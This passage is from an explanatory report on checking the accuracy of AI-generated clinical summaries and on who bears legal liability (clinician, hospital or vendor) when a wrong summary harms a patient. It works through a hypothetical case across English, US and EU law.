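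A random sample may also include too few patients like Mrs. Tran to measure their error rate well. If 5% of patients use an interpreter, a sample of 299 will include only about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 summaries has a serious error, the true rate for such patients could be as high as 18%. The hospital should draw a separate, larger sample for them, and perhaps another for patients on high-risk drugs. It should report these results separately, because mixing them with the random sample would distort the overall error rate.

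An update to the model can make earlier results obsolete. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to have vendors tell them about changes that might require an unplanned check. The quickest check is to run the old and new versions on the same charts, much as Stanford does for its automations, and look for new errors. But an error that affects one document in 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in a set of 100 charts, so the hospital should also audit more live documents in the weeks after an update.

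## Who is accountable when a clinician relies on a wrong AI summary?

A clinician who signs or relies on a wrong AI summary can face a negligence claim and professional discipline. The hospital may have to pay compensation. Patients will usually find the software vendor hardest to hold to account.

These answers come from older rules because no reported judgment appears to concern a patient harmed by a wrong AI summary. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though some may be under way privately. The known lawsuits concern other issues. In San Diego, for example, a patient sued a health system, alleging that it recorded his visit without proper consent, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review.

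| Form of accountability | What the patient or regulator must show | Who can be held to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The clinician fell short of professional standards, whether or not anyone was harmed | Licensed clinicians |
| Negligence | Someone who owed the patient a duty of care was careless, and this caused harm | Clinicians, hospitals and possibly vendors |
| Failure of informed consent | The clinician did not disclose a material risk or alternative, and the patient would otherwise have avoided the harm by choosing differently | The treating clinician and often the employer |
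| Hospital liability | An employee was negligent, or the hospital itself was careless in choosing the tool, training staff or setting workloads | The hospital |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused harm; the patient often need not prove carelessness | The manufacturer and sometimes other suppliers |

### Professional discipline

Regulators can restrict or withdraw a clinician's license, but they do not award compensation. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* adds that developers and employers who create, test or update a tool remain responsible for that work, but the GMC cannot discipline a software company.

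Medical boards and the organizations that defend doctors give similar advice about records. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018), amended in January 2026, makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of notes produced with AI. Medical Protection (2026), a UK defense organization, advises doctors to make sure AI-transcribed notes don't omit potentially relevant information.

Regulators differ on how much checking they expect. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026) asks doctors to check AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable". In New South Wales, the Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* tells clinicians to review an AI scribe's transcript every time and adds, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." A doctor who checked only the medicines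 and allergies might meet the New Zealand standard but not the New South Wales one.

Complaints about alleged misuse of AI are still rare. HSJ (2026), a British health service journal, reported that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC investigated two of the 2025 complaints and closed the other six at the first stage. The nursing regulator had received five since the start of 2025 and fully investigated one.

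### Negligence in Mrs. Tran's case

Suppose the triage nurse records Mrs. Tran's blood thinner in a one-line entry, but the summary software skips short entries. The emergency doctor signs a summary that omits the drug. The ward doctor relies on it and prescribes a second anti-clotting drug, and Mrs. Tran bleeds into her brain.

In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. This is the Bolam test, as qualified by the later case of Bolitho. American courts also rely mainly on expert evidence about what a reasonably careful clinician would have done.

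On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI (Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). The statement is guidance and does not change the law. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks that the Bolam test can deal with AI and that reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. Professionals who don't understand a tool well enough, or don't oversee its output, risk a finding of negligence.

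The sending doctor would argue that the hospital gave her the tool and that its earlier drafts had been reliable. She could add that other doctors sign such drafts after a quick read. That would help her under the Bolam test, but a court could still reject the practice as illogical. Her position is weak because one of the first things to establish after a blow to the head is whether the patient takes a blood thinner, and the answer was in the chart. She would have a better defense if the summary had omitted something obscure, such as a mild reaction to an antibiotic 20 years earlier.

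The ward doctor would say he was entitled to trust a summary signed by a colleague. Doctors could not work if they had to repeat every examination. But he was about to prescribe a drug that can cause bleeding, and a careful doctor would normally check what else the patient takes. His defense would be weaker still if he had relied on an unsigned chart summary, because no colleague would have vouched for it.

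Mrs. Tran must also prove causation. She was already taking a blood thinner when she hit her head, so she might have bled anyway. If experts put the risk of a bleed at 2% with her usual drug alone and 6% with both drugs, the second drug would account for (6 − 2)/6, or about 67%, of such bleeds, and she could argue that it more likely than not caused hers. If the risks were 4% and 6%, the share would be only 33%.

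She might still recover in England by showing that the second drug made the bleed worse. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the rule on "material contribution to damage" could not apply to AI. For an American claim, *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, describes a similar chain: a significant AI error, a physician who fails to correct it, a record below the standard of care, and resulting harm.

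### The hospital's position

An NHS hospital would probably have to compensate Mrs. Tran if either of the doctors it employs was negligent, because an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work (vicarious liability). An NHS trust also has a duty of care to patients that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, according to Clyde & Co.

NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, expects patients to sue the NHS organization far more often than the developer. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that the schemes cover negligence claims involving AI, even if staff use an unapproved tool, provided they use it for NHS care in the course of their employment. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use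 of AI in NHS* reports NHS England's warning that family doctors' practices may still be liable for claims arising from AI.

American hospitals are also legally responsible for their employees, but many US doctors are independent contractors. If Mrs. Tran's doctor was a contractor, she might have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own or was itself careless. She would have a good argument if the hospital knew the software skipped short entries but did not tell its doctors. Evidence that doctors had two minutes to approve each summary would also help her.

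### The vendor's position

The vendor would argue that it sold a drafting tool for clinicians to check, and that the hospital decided how to use it. Mrs. Tran has no contract with the vendor, so she would have to rely on negligence or product liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that contracts often settle who bears the risk of AI, and that the question is harder when there is no contract.

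In negligence, her best argument is that the vendor chose to skip short entries and should have known that nurses use them to record medicines. The vendor would reply that it had explained this limit to the hospital. If it had, the hospital would be more to blame for not warning its doctors. If it hadn't, a general instruction to "review all output" would be a poor excuse, because doctors would have had no reason to suspect that entries were missing.

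### What a disclaimer or an edit log changes

Most disclaimers are warnings that AI can make mistakes and that clinicians must check its output. The warning doesn't bind Mrs. Tran, who never agreed to it, but it can affect how a court divides the blame. An edit log matters more because it can show what each person did.

| Party | Effect of a general warning to check the draft | Effect of an edit log |
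|---|---|---|
| Sending doctor | Weakens her defense, because she knew she had to check | Helps if she opened the nurse's entries; hurts if she signed within seconds |
| Ward doctor | Weakens his defense if the warning was on the summary he read | Shows whether he opened the chart before prescribing |
| Hospital | Shows that it told staff to check, but not that it gave them time | Hurts if hasty approval was routine and managers ignored it |
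| Vendor | Supports its claim that it expected review, unless it concealed a specific gap | Clears the software if the draft mentioned the drug and a person deleted it |

In the London case, where staff filed the original summary instead of the corrected one, a log could distinguish the reviewer's mistake from the software's. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was used and how clinicians considered its output. Clyde & Co goes further for chatbots, recommending that clinicians document the prompt and why they agreed with the answer. Summary tools are meant to save time, so automatic logs are more realistic for them than that much writing.

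Patients may struggle to get this evidence. In August 2026, a Washington trial court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that the state's medical records law did not entitle a patient to the recording used for an AI-drafted note. The court considered the recording an administrative aid, Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The American Medical Association (AMA), which published Henry's article, had argued for that outcome, comparing recordings to dictation and handwritten notes.

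The comparison is reasonable for protecting rough notes, but a recording may be the only proof that a patient mentioned a drug that the software left out. The ruling concerned access to records, so it does not settle whether a patient suing for malpractice could obtain a recording through the courts.

### Failure of informed consent

Mrs. Tran's bleed on the ward does not fit a consent claim well. The ward doctor should have told her about the risks of the second drug, but he could not have explained the added danger of combining it with a drug he did not know she was taking. Her complaint is really one of negligence, because he should have known she was taking it.

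The claim would fit better if the AI-translated form for her polyp removal had omitted the risk of bleeding and she had then bled after the procedure. She would have to show that nobody told her about the risk through an interpreter either, and that she would have refused or postponed the procedure if she had known. English courts ask what the patient herself would have done, while courts in many US states ask what a reasonable patient would have decided.

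The gastroenterologist would be accountable for this failure because he has the duty to explain the procedure. If no translator had reviewed the form, he would find it harder to show that he had informed her properly.

### Is the software a product?

Product liability can help a patient when no clinician was careless. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims for defective products without proof of negligence, but whether it covers software on its own is unclear. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot used by a clinician might not. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the Act's definition of a product.

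The Medical Protection Society argues that this gap could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system (New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). The health department said it would review the society's recommendations (eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*).

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A suit against OpenAI tests whether product liability covers a chatbot's design, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. Even if the plaintiff wins, an AI summary in a hospital is a different case because a clinician is supposed to check it before it affects the patient.

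The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older software remains under the previous rules, although a substantial update after that date can bring it under the new ones.

A patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

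If Mrs. Tran lived in the EU, the provision on third parties would help her most. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when a defect and someone else's act or omission both caused the harm. The vendor would therefore owe her the same amount even if the ward doctor had failed to open the chart, but it might recover part of the money from the hospital. It also couldn't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

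She would still have to prove that the software was defective, and one omission may not be enough. The vendor could say that nobody is entitled to expect a complete summary from a drafting tool. She would answer that skipping all short entries is a design flaw, and the Directive's recitals state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The recitals also exclude mere information from the definition of a product, so the vendor might argue that the summary's content was at fault, not the software. That argument looks weak because the software produced the content, but courts have yet to decide it.

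The EU withdrew a separate proposal on negligence involving AI in 2025, so claims against doctors and hospitals remain under national law.

### California's AB 2575

California came close to limiting one of the vendor's main defenses, which is that a superseding cause led to the harm. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the harm, so the earlier wrongdoer is not liable. A vendor whose software omitted the blood thinner might argue that the ward doctor's failure to check the chart was the superseding cause of the bleed.

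AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from using a clinician's failure to override it as a defense. It would have covered hospitals as well as vendors. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), defendants could still have disputed causation, presented evidence that others were partly at fault, and shown that they had given clear warnings. The bill would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual clinicians. California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously.

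The bill might not have helped Mrs. Tran much. It used the same definition of decision support as AB 1979, the law requiring independent clinical judgment, and it is unclear whether that definition covers plain summaries. It also referred to failing to "override" an output, which fits a wrong recommendation better than an omission. A vendor could argue that the ward doctor had nothing to override and that his mistake was failing to check the chart.

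The bill would also have protected workers from retaliation based solely on their decision to override or rely on such a system. National Nurses United, a union, supported the bill, arguing that it would stop developers and deployers from easily evading accountability. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and companies opposed it, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that clinicians already keep full oversight and responsibility. The coalition also warned that workers could ignore potentially life-saving advice without supervision, and that providers could face liability for disciplining clinicians who made mistakes.

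The last two objections were overstated as criticisms of the version that reached the governor. That version required workers to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except policies that made them accept the software's output. It also let employers present other reasons for disciplining a worker.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely based on" test for retaliation impractical and said the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both reasons concern the employment provisions, not the ban on the superseding-cause defense. He praised the bill's goals and urged lawmakers to return to the subject, so the liability provision could reappear in a separate bill.

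The veto leaves the defense available, but it may not succeed. Courts are reluctant to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the first party should have foreseen it. Physicians in a simulation missed two-thirds of faulty drafts, so a vendor would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a clinician missing an omission.

### Who should bear the loss?

The case for holding **the clinician who signs** responsible is that only a clinician can examine the patient, ask about medicines and judge whether a summary makes sense. Holding the clinician responsible also gives them a reason to check the summary and stops everyone from blaming the machine. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents US licensing boards, leans toward this view. It made human accountability one of the themes of its AI guidance (FSMB, 2024), and in May 2026 it set up a workgroup to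 draft recommendations on AI for the boards (FSMB, 2026).

At the pace estimated earlier, comparing a summary with a long chart takes about 80 minutes. A doctor who took over 12 such patients would need 16 hours to check their summaries, so she couldn't fulfill a duty to verify everything.

A formula proposed by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947 helps to show how much checking is reasonable. It treats failing to take a precaution as negligent if

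B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, so a full check costs $200. If one summary in 100 contains a serious error, one in 20 of those errors injures someone, and the average loss is $300,000, the expected loss is $150 per summary. A full check would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every error. But if a two-minute check of medicines and allergies prevented a third of that loss, it would save $50 for $5.

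These figures are invented, and if the error rate were twice as high, the full check would be worthwhile too. Malpractice courts rely more on expert evidence than on this formula. But the example shows why it is fair to blame the sending doctor for missing a blood thinner after a head injury, and much less fair to blame her for every omission in a long chart.

One possible answer is the parties that control design and workload, such as the vendor and the hospital. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, objected in 2024 that FSMB's principles would make physicians solely liable. Law360 reports that he would place responsibility on whoever is best positioned to mitigate the harm. In Mrs. Tran's case, the vendor could have included short entries, and the hospital could have given doctors more time. Either change would protect more patients than one doctor taking more care with her own.

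In its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), Public Citizen complains that clinicians remain liable while AI companies seek to avoid equal accountability. It wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians reject AI output, so that the boards don't just assume oversight exists.

But control is divided, and the sending doctor could have found this drug in the chart. Putting the whole loss on vendors could also make summaries worse. A company that feared a lawsuit over every omission might include nearly everything, leaving the ward doctor with a summary almost as long as the chart.

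Sharing the loss among **everyone who contributed** fits Mrs. Tran's case best, because the software's design, the hospital's arrangements and both doctors' checks all failed. If an English court awarded her £1 million and found the NHS trust 80% responsible, including its doctors' share, and the vendor 20%, she could recover the full sum from the trust. The trust could then claim £200,000 from the vendor. In US states that make each defendant pay only its own share, she might have to pursue the vendor separately and would lose that part if the vendor could not pay.

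Contracts can settle in advance how liability is divided. NHS Resolution advises health organizations to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree on how to recover money after a claim. A large hospital may get those terms, but a small practice may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Statutory rules such as the EU's protect patients regardless of the contract, so they are more useful where the buyer has little bargaining power.
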